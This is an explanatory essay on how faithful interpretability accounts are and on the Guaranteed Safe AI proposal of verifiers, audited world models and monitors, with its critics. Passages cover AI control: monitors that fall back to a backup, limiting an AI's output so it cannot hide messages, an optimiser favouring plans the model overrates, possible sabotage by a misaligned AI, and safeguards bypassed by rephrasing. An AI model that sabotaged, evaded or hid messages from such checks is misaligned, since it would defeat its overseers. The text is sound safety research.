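An account is *faithful* if the network computes its answers in the way the account describes. One test is to replace part of the network with the account's simplified version and compare the outputs. Another is a *causal intervention*, in which a researcher overwrites only one internal quantity while the network runs and checks whether the output changes as the account predicts. An intervention that removes a component or holds its output constant is called an *ablation*.

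Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that researchers usually call a method faithful if interventions confirm that the features it highlights cause the behaviour. They also write that these causal findings often don't hold when the inputs change.

### Brackets nested deeper than before

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, looked for this breakdown in small transformers. They trained the networks on 200,000 strings of balanced brackets, such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket nested at most ten deep. The task was to predict the right closing bracket. Plots of the networks' internal states suggested an algorithm much like one that people had already written by hand:

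1. The first layer works out the depth at each position, meaning the number of brackets still open.
2. The second layer attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, and the network predicts its partner.

After the input `([]`, one bracket is still open. The most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is the round one, so the network should predict a round closing bracket.

The researchers then simplified the second layer in three separate ways. The first projected the queries and keys onto the few directions in which they vary most, the second replaced each query and key with the nearest of a small number of typical vectors, and the third gave all the attention to the highest-scoring bracket. The first two depend on a sample of 1,000 training strings, while the third needs no data.

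On familiar bracket patterns, a network with its queries and keys reduced to four dimensions matched nearly 100% of the original network's predictions. On new patterns of the same depth, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. An expert who relied on the simplified version would have predicted errors that the original did not make. The third method's simplified network matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where the original got about 75% right and the simplified version did slightly better. An expert who relied on it would have slightly overestimated the original's accuracy on deeper nesting.

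One reason is that the strongest patterns in the queries and keys are coarse, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. After ([], this is enough to identify the round bracket as the one to close, because the square bracket is at depth 2. After ([{}], the current depth is also 1, but the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth is the curly one, at depth 3, so a rule that uses only odd and even would wrongly predict a curly closing bracket. The original network also encodes finer distinctions, but these account for less of the variation, so the simplification drops them. When the researchers kept eight dimensions, the simplified version did badly on some strings at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right.

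Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that fitting the simplification to more varied strings might help, but this requires examples from the new conditions. A feature can also be weak in every sample and still be essential. They compare the problem to research on the retina, which long relied on simple bars and grids. Tests with natural images later revealed neurons that respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

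They also trained larger networks to complete Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed more predictions in the new languages than in Java. The gap was largest for names that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying the head that seems to copy such names reduced agreement with the original network to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in a new language. Java with deeper nesting showed no gap, perhaps because other clues in real code indicate which bracket comes next. These networks were tiny by current standards, and simplifying a whole circuit at once might change more predictions than simplifying one head.

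### Features in language models

The usual readable stand-in for a language model is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses the language model's internal state as a sum of a few *features* from a long list. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted up to 34 million features from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's state. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

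Later work has found cases where explanations did not hold on new inputs. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing requests that researchers had found in chat-formatted text, but that did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested features from five families of small open models by paraphrasing the input. In one example, a minor rewording of a sentence about culturing a pathogen changed its features to ones about workplace culture. Someone screening requests by reading the features would have let the reworded version through.

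They compared the 20 strongest features before and after each change. Their overlap scores imply that about 11 of the 20 stayed the same for GPT-2 when one word was replaced with a synonym, and about 5 when the whole sentence was rephrased. For Gemma 2, the figures were about 18 and 14. Some of the features probably changed because the network's computation did, rather than because of a fault in the stand-in. GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the one-synonym changes.

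### A trace that predicts without causing

These studies test whether an account of a network is faithful. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an account predicts the network's behaviour on unseen data, and found that this is a separate question from faithfulness.

Researchers trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of round brackets, using a million examples whose labels were consistent with two rules. Under the *counting rule*, a string passes if it has as many closing as opening brackets. The *nesting rule* also requires every closing bracket to come after its partner. Under both rules, `(())` passes and `(())))` fails. The training data had no strings like `))((`, which pass only under the counting rule. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, so the researchers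 could not tell from that accuracy which rule a network had learned.

On 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, most networks clearly followed one rule or the other. A few single-layer networks instead accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They could not have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it gets half of the negative examples wrong. Li and colleagues suspect the shortcut was left over from early training and the networks had learned to suppress it only on the kind of string seen in training.

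The researchers then tried to predict each network's rule from its attention patterns on familiar strings alone. They looked for attention heads that separate *violations* (positions by which more brackets have closed than opened) from other positions. Networks with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Similar statistics also predicted the rule for held-out networks.

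In many networks, these heads interfere with applying the nesting rule to new strings, although an expert would naturally conclude that they carry it out. The researchers tested the heads' role by forcing every head to spread its attention equally. Networks whose heads consistently attend to violations became worse at applying the rule to new strings, as expected, but networks with another, far more common type of head became better at it. Heads of this type attend to violations only when the string's last position is a violation, and to the non-violating positions otherwise.

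The ablation's effects also depended on the data. It reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who ran the standard intervention test on familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

The team repeated the study with 79 networks that turn English statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Networks with a head that attends to the main verb's "does" tended to use the correct grammatical rule on new sentences, but ablating the head had almost no effect.

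Like a symptom in the sixteen prediction tasks, the attention pattern can be useful for prediction without being a cause, but only if it arises in the same way in every network. Li and colleagues trained all 270 networks with similar methods and could measure which rule each one followed. With a different training method, networks might develop heads of this kind without following the rule. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real models do not come in groups of hundreds whose behaviour is known.

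### The case for causal identification

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, take the opposite side. They sort claims about networks by the evidence each needs, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
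|---|---|---|
| Association | Researchers can tell from the activations whether the model will refuse | Whether those activations produce the refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts | Whether there are other routes, and whether this works on new prompts |
| Counterfactual | For this prompt, the change would have produced a refusal | Whether the same is true of any other prompt |

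Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supports. Typically, a paper called a set of components *the* circuit for a behaviour after showing only that changing those components changes the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable results.

Their main demand is *identification*. Evidence identifies a quantity if every explanation that fits the evidence gives that quantity the same value. Suppose one autoencoder describes sound recordings with two numbers, the loudness of speech s and the loudness of music m, and another uses u = s + m and w = s − m. Both reconstruct every recording equally well, because s = (u + w)/2 and m = (u − w)/2. So the reconstruction error can't show that an autoencoder's first number measures the loudness of speech. Requiring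 sparse features narrows the choice, but several sparse solutions can still fit about equally well.

Researchers can often settle the question with data in which the concepts vary separately. If every sad review in the data is about films and every happy one is about food, no method can separate mood from topic. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts and provably recovers the concepts that vary between them, up to their order and scale. If two concepts always change together, it recovers only the mixture. An expert therefore knows to check whether the concepts vary separately in the data before she trusts a label, which she could not learn from an accuracy or interpretability score.

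Some researchers prefer to judge interpretability by whether it helps on practical test tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in real use. They cite detectors built on autoencoder features that did well in testing but failed when the data changed.

If their title means that claims generalise *only* with causal identification, the 270 networks are a counterexample, since the heads predicted behaviour on new strings without causing it. In the text they argue, more defensibly, that without identification nobody can guarantee that a finding will carry over or tell beforehand when it will fail. Li and colleagues offer no such guarantee, and their ablations support part of this argument by showing how badly an intervention on familiar inputs can misrepresent a component's role on new ones.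 They also cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which causal features predicted errors on new inputs better than other features did.

But Joshi and colleagues don't test their argument experimentally, and their guarantees hold only if the assumptions about the data are true. An expert with a single large network can't measure correlations across a population of networks, because nobody trains hundreds of versions of it. Identification is then the better aim, but it is hard to achieve because she would have to know that the concepts she cares about vary independently in the data.

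### A network that predicts orbits

Even a faithful account of a network describes only the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers need outside evidence to establish what a network's mechanisms reveal about the world. One way to get this evidence is to train a network in a domain with a known law and check whether it has learned that law.

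In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for held-out orbits had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

To find out whether it had learned more than the shape of orbits, they used what they call an *inductive bias probe*. The idea is that a network's assumptions show in how it extrapolates from a little data:

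1. Choose a law and the *state* it depends on. For planets, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Invent many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state.
3. Train the network a little further on each dataset, then record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Check whether inputs with the same state get the same prediction, and inputs with different states get different ones.

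When there are finitely many states and the answers are yes or no, the last step gives two scores:

- respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)
- distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Both scores are needed, because a network that always gives the same answer gets 1 on the first and 0 on the second. For the orbits, the researchers used a continuous version and compared the network with a model that received the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with nearly the same state.

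They also trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Even with 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as training data, its predictions were poor. Then they trained it on forces in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. For the model that received the true state, the search found Newton's law every time.

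The five formulas are probably a sign that no simple formula fits, rather than five laws that the network uses. Part of the force test may also be harsher than it looks. The force depends on the planet's mass, but a planet much lighter than its sun follows the same orbit whatever its mass, so positions alone reveal almost nothing about it. Still, the network did not need the mass to learn that the force points towards the sun and weakens with distance.

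Experiments with the board game Othello suggested what such networks learn instead. The researchers trained a transformer on records of games, and its top choice of next move was legal about 90% of the time. They also trained similar networks further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. Training a network to predict the next move rewards it only for getting the legal moves right. On the two probe scores, the transformer trained on games (0.70 and 0.62) did no better than one that started from random weights (0.71 and 0.84). Across types of network, those with better probe results also learned new tasks about the board more easily, so the probe measures something useful.

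Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the orbit network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own randomly initialised vector. The vectors for neighbouring bins therefore started out as unrelated as those for distant ones, and the network had to learn from data which bins lie close together. It learned this only roughly, so a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds, and the network could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

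They replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. They also changed how many past positions the network could use. In Newton's theory, two are enough if the time step Δt is short:

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous − (GM/r³) × current × Δt²

Liu and colleagues report that a network given a long history of a planet's positions fits an ellipse to them, as Kepler did, while one given only the immediate past develops an internal representation of the gravitational force. Both predict undisturbed orbits, but if a passing star pushed the planet, only the second would have a term for the force that could change to reflect the push.

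This is an improvement, though on easier data with one planet and the same solar mass every time. It also depended on knowing the answer in advance, as the researchers shortened the history because Newton's equation needs only two positions. In a field without a known law, an expert could not tell which of the two networks had learned the better model.

### Proving accuracy from an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested explanations more strictly in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, by using them to prove how accurate a network is. Their transformers have one layer and one attention head, and return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can also check all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

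Their simple account of one network is that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. For the input 12, 40, 41, 7, the number 41 gets 77% of the attention and 40 gets nearly all the rest, so the network answers 41. For 40, 40, 40, 41, the single 41 gets only 53% and the three 40s share 47%. An expert can tell from this account that mistakes are likely when the input contains several copies of one number and a slightly larger one.

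The proofs give a lower bound on the network's average accuracy over all possible inputs. The simplest proof runs the network on every input. A shorter proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. This is enough because attention takes averages, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the output further towards a wrong answer than the worst single number in the mixture would. Even shorter proofs rely on the rest of the explanation, and assume the worst case for everything it leaves unexplained. The table shows averages over 151 networks trained from different random starts.

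| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole account | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the direct path from input to output | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on what is left over | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

Let v be the number of possible values, k the length of the input and d the width of the network. The computation needed for the three main proofs grows like v^(k+1)·k·d, v³k² and v²(k² + d). Lengthening the input from four numbers to five multiplies the computation by 80 for the first proof, 1.6 for the second and 1.2 for the third. Proofs for longer inputs therefore stay feasible only if researchers understand the network, but each simplification lowers the accuracy they can prove.

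These proofs have an advantage over every other test in this section, because a wrong account leads to a weak bound but never to a false one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this reason for grading explanations from any source, and mentions follow-up work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. The researchers worked out their account from one network, and it held for all 151.

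The proofs cover every possible input, so no input can be new, but the proven accuracy bound of 95.3% treats all inputs as equally likely. It leaves about 790,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong. If users mostly entered near-ties, the bound would give little assurance about accuracy, and the researchers would have to recompute it for those inputs.

The main obstacle to larger networks is what Gross and colleagues call *structureless noise*, the many small errors that no explanation accounts for. If there are 100 of them, each of size 0.1 and random in sign, they typically add up to about 1, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, 10. In one attempted proof, simplifying each of several matrices separately gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason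 why such errors cancel out.

For language models, Ladner and Althoff prove a more modest result. For every mixture of synonyms in a given sentence, an interpretable replacement for a layer stays within a certain distance of the original layer, though this does not show that the model's answers are right. At the first layer of GPT-2, the certified error is below 1 for each number in the layer's state, about as much as the paraphrases change that state. The certified errors are larger in later layers, and not only because the proofs are too cautious, since attacks also found larger errors there. Retraining the replacement with the proof in mind reduced the certified error by about 90% at the layer they tested, but the method could still guarantee that the paraphrases would preserve only two or three of the 20 strongest features.

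Current verification tools can't track a set of paraphrases through the whole network, so Ladner and Althoff rebuilt the set at each layer from the states they had observed there. Each guarantee therefore holds for a single layer, and only near one sentence.

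## Guaranteed Safe AI: proofs relative to an audited world model

So far, researchers can turn an explanation of a transformer into a proof only for tiny networks or single layers. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach they call *guaranteed safe AI*, which doesn't require explaining the network. An AI system proposes an action, and a separate program checks it against a model of the world before anybody carries it out. People have to trust the world model and, ideally, be able to read it.

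Advocates of Guaranteed Safe AI want proofs mainly because tests can find failures but can't show that there are none. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They would like AI safety to be more like structural engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better structural theory has since helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

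### Three parts and a dam

Suppose an AI system operates the sluices of a dam above a town. The approach has three parts:

- The safety specification might be that the river in the town stays below four metres all year with a probability of at least 99.99%.
- The world model describes how rain and the sluices change the river's level.
- The *verifier* is a program that looks for a proof that the AI's schedule for the sluices meets the specification in the world model. If it finds none, the operators reject the schedule and use a simpler backup.

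Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. This is the fourth condition for expert checking, that the model leaves out nothing that matters. The verifier has only the model to work with, so it can't check this condition.

Some specifications are easy to write and others are nearly impossible. Engineers can state precisely that nobody may log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that an AI chip must work only in approved places. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because the harm depends on what the reader does with the advice, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute for harm may work well in ordinary cases but stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for the substitute.

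Verifiers also vary in strength. The weakest only run tests. Stronger ones search the possible inputs in a way that would cover them all if the search ran forever, and the strongest prove that the probability of failure is below a stated number. Such a proof is hard to find but easy to check, and the program that checks it can be a few hundred lines long, so nobody has to follow the proof themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore hope to leave most of the proving to AI systems. Human judgement is still necessary for the specification and the world model.

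### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | What people have to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Assumptions hidden in the training data and the AI's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The simulator's accuracy in new situations |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough weight to particular human-made models | The human-made models, and the generator elsewhere |
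| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that domain experts have fully audited | The experts |
| 4 | A model proved to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics | Those laws, where they are accurate |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | The specification |

Level 5 suits properties like "this program always returns a sorted list", which don't depend on the weather or on anyone's behaviour. One system can combine levels, for example a strict model of its sensors with a weaker model of the people around it.

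Dalrymple and colleagues rank models that engineers write by hand generously, at level 4 or 5, and mention aircraft controllers as a setting where engineers have written such models. But the model in the ACAS X proofs assumed that the intruder flies straight, and real intruders can turn, so it was not sound with respect to physics. It fits better at level 3, as a causal model whose limits experts knew and listed.

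### What an audit would involve

At level 3, the guarantee depends on whether experts can judge a causal model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write such models as *probabilistic programs*, which are ordinary programs with random steps, and that people could then audit them. For the dam, part of the program might be:

```
rain   = random draw from the rainfall distribution
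runoff = 0.6 * rain
level  = level + runoff - outflow(sluices)
```

A hydrologist can check each line, and may know that 0.6 is too low for a valley with clay soil. She also has to notice any missing line, such as one for a second dam upstream.

The definition of level 3 does not include a description of a full audit or a way to tell whether one has succeeded. In 1987, many cardiologists would probably have approved a mistaken model in which drugs prevent sudden death by suppressing extra heartbeats. The test at level 2 is weaker still, since a generator can pass it by giving enough weight to the published models, which at that time included the mistaken one.

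An audit could have helped if one cardiologist had insisted on a second model, in which the drugs also kill by another route. A verifier that requires safety in every model would then have rejected the drugs, and CAST later showed that this would have been the right decision. But the same rule would reject any drug with a known danger of unknown size. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a verifier to weight models by their probability, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the co-authors, bases a separate proposal on this approach.

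Model size is another difficulty. An AI-written program for a power grid would be far longer than the models that seem to have overloaded participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, answers some of its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She suggests that AI assistants could help with audits by showing experts the consequences of a model that would surprise them most. The hydrologist might see a simulated year in which the town floods in a dry July, and be asked whether this could happen. This is a good way to find errors in the model's existing lines, but it is less useful for finding an upstream dam it omits, because the model can't generate a year in which that dam opens. The assistant would have to get the idea of a dam from elsewhere, such as the scientific literature. Ammann doesn't want AI to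 do the modelling alone, since people would then inherit its mistakes, or any sabotage if it were misaligned.

### Proved against physics

A model is a *sound abstraction* of physics if it includes every behaviour that the laws of physics allow, though it may also include others. Ammann distinguishes between accuracy and exactness. If a system's temperature turns out to be 31 degrees, the statement that it will stay below 50 degrees is accurate but not exact.

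For example, suppose a heater can warm a room by up to 5 degrees an hour, and the room can lose up to 3. If the room starts at 20 degrees, the model only bounds the temperature between 17 and 25 after one hour, and between 5 and 45 after five. A verifier can prove that the temperature stays below 50 for five hours but not for six. If the model includes a thermostat that switches the heater off at 30 degrees, the verifier can prove that the temperature never exceeds 35, but the proof depends on the thermostat working.

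Many useful models are not sound in this sense. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber of the bat. According to Ammann, the simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most humans, but nobody has proven a limit on the simulation's error.

Physical theories have limits of validity, as Le Verrier's successors found with Mercury. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore add to the specification a requirement that the system stay in conditions where current theories are known to be accurate. Physicists now know these limits well enough for a dam or a computer chip. The greater obstacle is the amount of computation required. Andrew Dickson, one of the critics to whom Ammann replies, points out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for twenty minutes of simulated time. The proposed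 remedy is to build models in layers, as scientists do when they describe a fluid by its molecules and molecules by their atoms, and to prove that each layer is sound relative to the one below, but nobody has built such layers all the way from atoms to a patient or a voter.

### People as sets of behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They propose instead to list each person's possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities, and to require the plan to be safe for every listed behaviour.

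A self-driving car that travels at 10 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² stops after 2.5 seconds and 15 metres. If the model allows pedestrians to walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, a pedestrian can cover 5 metres in that time. A verifier can then approve this speed only if nobody ahead is within 5 metres of the car's path, which is rare in a town. To let the car drive normally, the modellers have to exclude some behaviour, such as stepping off the kerb without looking. People occasionally do that, and the proof does not cover those cases.

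The set therefore has to include what people really do without growing so large that the AI can do nothing useful. The behaviour that mattered at Überlingen, obeying an air traffic controller, is outside the set of pilot behaviours in the ACAS X proofs. An expert can widen the set to include such a behaviour once she has thought of it.

AI systems that might manipulate people are a harder case. One reader of Ammann's reply asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Her reply contains a partial answer: limit how much the AI can communicate. If the AI must prove that its solution is the only correct one, it can only give that solution or decline to answer. It then can't hide a message in its choice of solution, and has at most one bit of influence per question. Another reader suggested modelling people as safe from any message shorter than some number of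 bits, but nobody knows what that number is. Few practical tasks have a single correct solution, though Ammann would accept a limit on how much choice the AI has instead.

### An error rate for each step

No world model is perfect, and Dalrymple and colleagues explain in a footnote how errors in the model weaken a guarantee. Suppose a verifier has proved that a plan is safe in the model for n steps, and that the model is wrong with a probability of at most e at each step. If the model is right at every step, the plan is safe in the world too. So the plan is safe with a probability of at least

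(1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate per step, e | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.00001 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time supports a guarantee of only 37% over 1,000 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth raises the guarantee to 90%. An AI that makes a decision every minute for a year takes 525,600 steps, and a 99% guarantee then requires an error rate of about 2 in 100 million.

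The formula gives a lower limit, because many errors in a model do no harm. But it holds only if the rate e limits the chance of an error at each step *given that there has been none so far*. Suppose a dam has exactly one flash flood a year that the model can't predict, equally likely to come at any of 1,000 steps. The model is then wrong at one step in a thousand, so the formula seems to give 37%, but the chance of a year without an error is zero.

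Ammann and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving the AI for a short period at a time, then checking again. With e = 0.001, the guarantee for a period of 50 steps is 95%. Over twenty such periods in a row, the guarantee still falls to 37% unless the operators find and correct errors in the model between periods.

Someone must then estimate e, the model's error rate per step. One way is to test the model and count its errors. If it makes none in m steps, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on its error rate at about 3/m, so showing that e is at most 0.0001 takes about 30,000 steps without an error. This works only if later steps come from the same conditions as the test. Engineers can also calculate an error rate from the failure rates of a system's parts. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in a thousand and their failures are independent, both miss the same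 pedestrian one time in a million. But if darkness and heavy rain tend to come together and each causes one of the sensors to fail, the true rate could be much closer to one in a thousand.

In electronics, theory and manufacturing tolerances help determine such numbers. In a poorly formalised domain, e would largely be an expert's opinion, and such opinions have a discouraging record. Le Verrier's limits for Neptune's distance excluded the true value, and so did most of Pathak and Shi's 95% intervals for K2 children without a school place. All three were among the people in their fields best qualified to estimate their own errors.

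An AI that searches for plans makes the problem worse. Suppose the world model wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 10,000, and the AI tries 10,000 dangerous plans. The chance that at least one gets through is 63%. The AI doesn't have to be malicious. Searching for the plan with the best predicted result favours plans that the model overrates. An error rate measured on ordinary plans is therefore a poor guide to how often the model is wrong about plans an optimiser has chosen.

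### Does the proof reach the world?

Critics mainly object that a proof is about the model and not the world. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its onboard software would run as designed, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, or about a short circuit or a defective transistor. One analysis he cites attributes about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software testing tool that about a million developers use, makes a similar point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He supports formal verification as one method among several, but he thinks the proposal only shifts the problem to convincing him that the world model matches reality. He would prefer experts to spend the time listing the threats and arguing about each one directly.

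Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model. She argues that a sound model can support conclusions about the world without being exact and without complete data on the initial state. Dalrymple and colleagues add that any strategy for safe AI depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument, and Pearl and Bareinboim defended causal diagrams in the same way.

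Dalrymple and colleagues go further and argue that if nobody can build a world model good enough to ensure that a system is safe, then presumably nobody can ensure it at all. This is too strong, because CAST showed that the drugs raised mortality although nobody knew how. A trial also rests on assumptions, but on fewer. But it has to expose people to the danger first, so it is no use for a disaster that could happen only once.

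They also argue that an AI could be a serious danger only if it could make complicated plans that work reliably, which would require the world to be predictable enough for accurate models to exist. But such an AI's model could be as unreadable as the rest of it, which would put the model at level 1, not level 3.

The defenders also rely on a monitor, a second program that compares what happens with what the world model predicts and hands control to a simple backup system if they differ. In one design that Ammann describes, the verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still bring the system to safety. This is similar to the weaker condition for ACAS X, which accepts an advisory if a later one can still prevent a collision.

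Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on Ammann's reply, calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That seems unfair, since engineers often add a second safeguard to a system they trust. But monitoring works only if the error can be detected before it causes harm. A monitor would soon detect a stuck river gauge. In CAST, the drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats as the model predicted, so monitoring those beats would not have warned of the harm.

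### How capable must the world model be?

A different objection is that a useful world model would have to be nearly as capable as the AI it checks. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued this against Skalse, one of the two lead authors, in an online discussion of the proposal. Suppose an AI writes software, and the world model has to predict whether the code has a hidden security hole. If the model can't tell secure code from insecure code, a cautious verifier has to reject all of it. A model that can tell them apart probably needs nearly as much skill as the AI that wrote the code. Making the model more conservative doesn't help.

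Skalse replied that the model has to predict only the variables in the specification, and only for the outputs the AI may produce. Engineers can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove things about a protocol without modelling the people who use it. He also compared the task to chess, where the rules are much simpler than a program that plays well, so a model of the rules is far easier to build and check than an explanation of the program. A proof from the rules that nobody can beat the program within a certain number of moves would cover every strategy, including those that human testers don't think of.

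Greenblatt was not persuaded, because the variables that matter for safety can depend on almost anything else. The history of the heart drugs supports him. The specification would have contained only one variable, whether the patient dies, but predicting it required knowing every route from the drug to death, including one that remained unknown even after the trial. Skalse's examples work because engineers and cryptographers have found ways to isolate their problems from the rest of the world or, in the case of chess, because people invented a short and complete set of rules.

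Even with perfect rules, the proof can take a lot of computation. If an opponent has about 30 legal moves at each turn, she can play five moves against a fixed program in about 24 million ways, and ten moves in about 590 trillion. A verifier needs some understanding of the game to avoid checking each sequence.

The two also disagreed about how far the examples extend. Skalse thought that AI tools might soon produce a detailed model of the human body, which researchers could use to prove that a new medicine is harmless. Greenblatt expected that any model good enough to be useful would have to be very capable. They can't settle this by argument, because it depends on how many important problems people can isolate from the rest of the world, as engineers do with bridges.

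### Certifying biological products

The dispute over biology shows how the meaning of a guarantee can change. The 2024 proposal includes an AI system that verifies, for each biological sequence someone wants to make, that the risk of harm is below a conservative limit. Dickson objected that precisely predicting what a new virus would do to a person requires simulating the whole body over years. Hatfield-Dodds said that a similar proposal asked for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

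Ammann replied that the critics were asking for precision where a loose limit would do. If every infection needs a certain early step, showing that the product can't cause that step is enough. She accepted that this test would also reject some useful treatments. The argument is sound for any harm that needs the step. But Dickson also pointed out that products can do harm in more than one way, so a biologist would have to confirm that the test covers all of them.

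Steve Omohundro, another co-author, described a different plan in his comment on Ammann's reply. A safety board decides which products are acceptable, and the proof shows only that a machine can't make anything else. This is much more feasible because the proof is about a machine that engineers designed. But it doesn't show that the products are safe, so the board has to make that biological judgement. The plan is also narrower than the application in the 2024 proposal.

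### Where the defenders think it fits

Ammann says the approach suits domains that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow quickly. She names electrical grids and supply chains as good candidates. She does not think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open. It is also less suitable where the outcome depends on what individuals do, unless their actions average out.

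Individual variation tends to average out in a large total, but only if the individuals act independently. If a million independent households each have a 1% chance of having the kettle on at a given moment, the total will be close to 10,000 and will seldom differ from that by more than 200. At half-time in a televised football final, the total can be much higher because many households put the kettle on together. The number of applicants to Boston's schools was also a total over thousands of families, and the forecast was wrong by hundreds because something had changed for many of them at once.

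Some applications in the 2024 proposal seem to fall outside these limits, such as a medical AI whose world model describes the human body and its surroundings, and an AI that designs interventions to stabilise the climate. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of powerful AI in general to argue that it is important. He considers the proposal "vaporware" until somebody demonstrates it.

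Ammann answers that narrow applications can still reduce general risks. If engineers could verify the software that runs power stations and water supplies, for example, a hostile AI or a criminal would have fewer ways to attack them. This is plausible, but making the world harder to attack does not guarantee anything about the AI.

### What became of the programme

The main test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed and directed it. Its original thesis, from early 2024, was that AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through verified gatekeepers.

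ARIA (2025) planned to give one organisation an £18 million grant to develop the machine learning that the approach needed. It stopped the selection in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so the abilities he had wanted to fund would probably soon exist anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win the grant.

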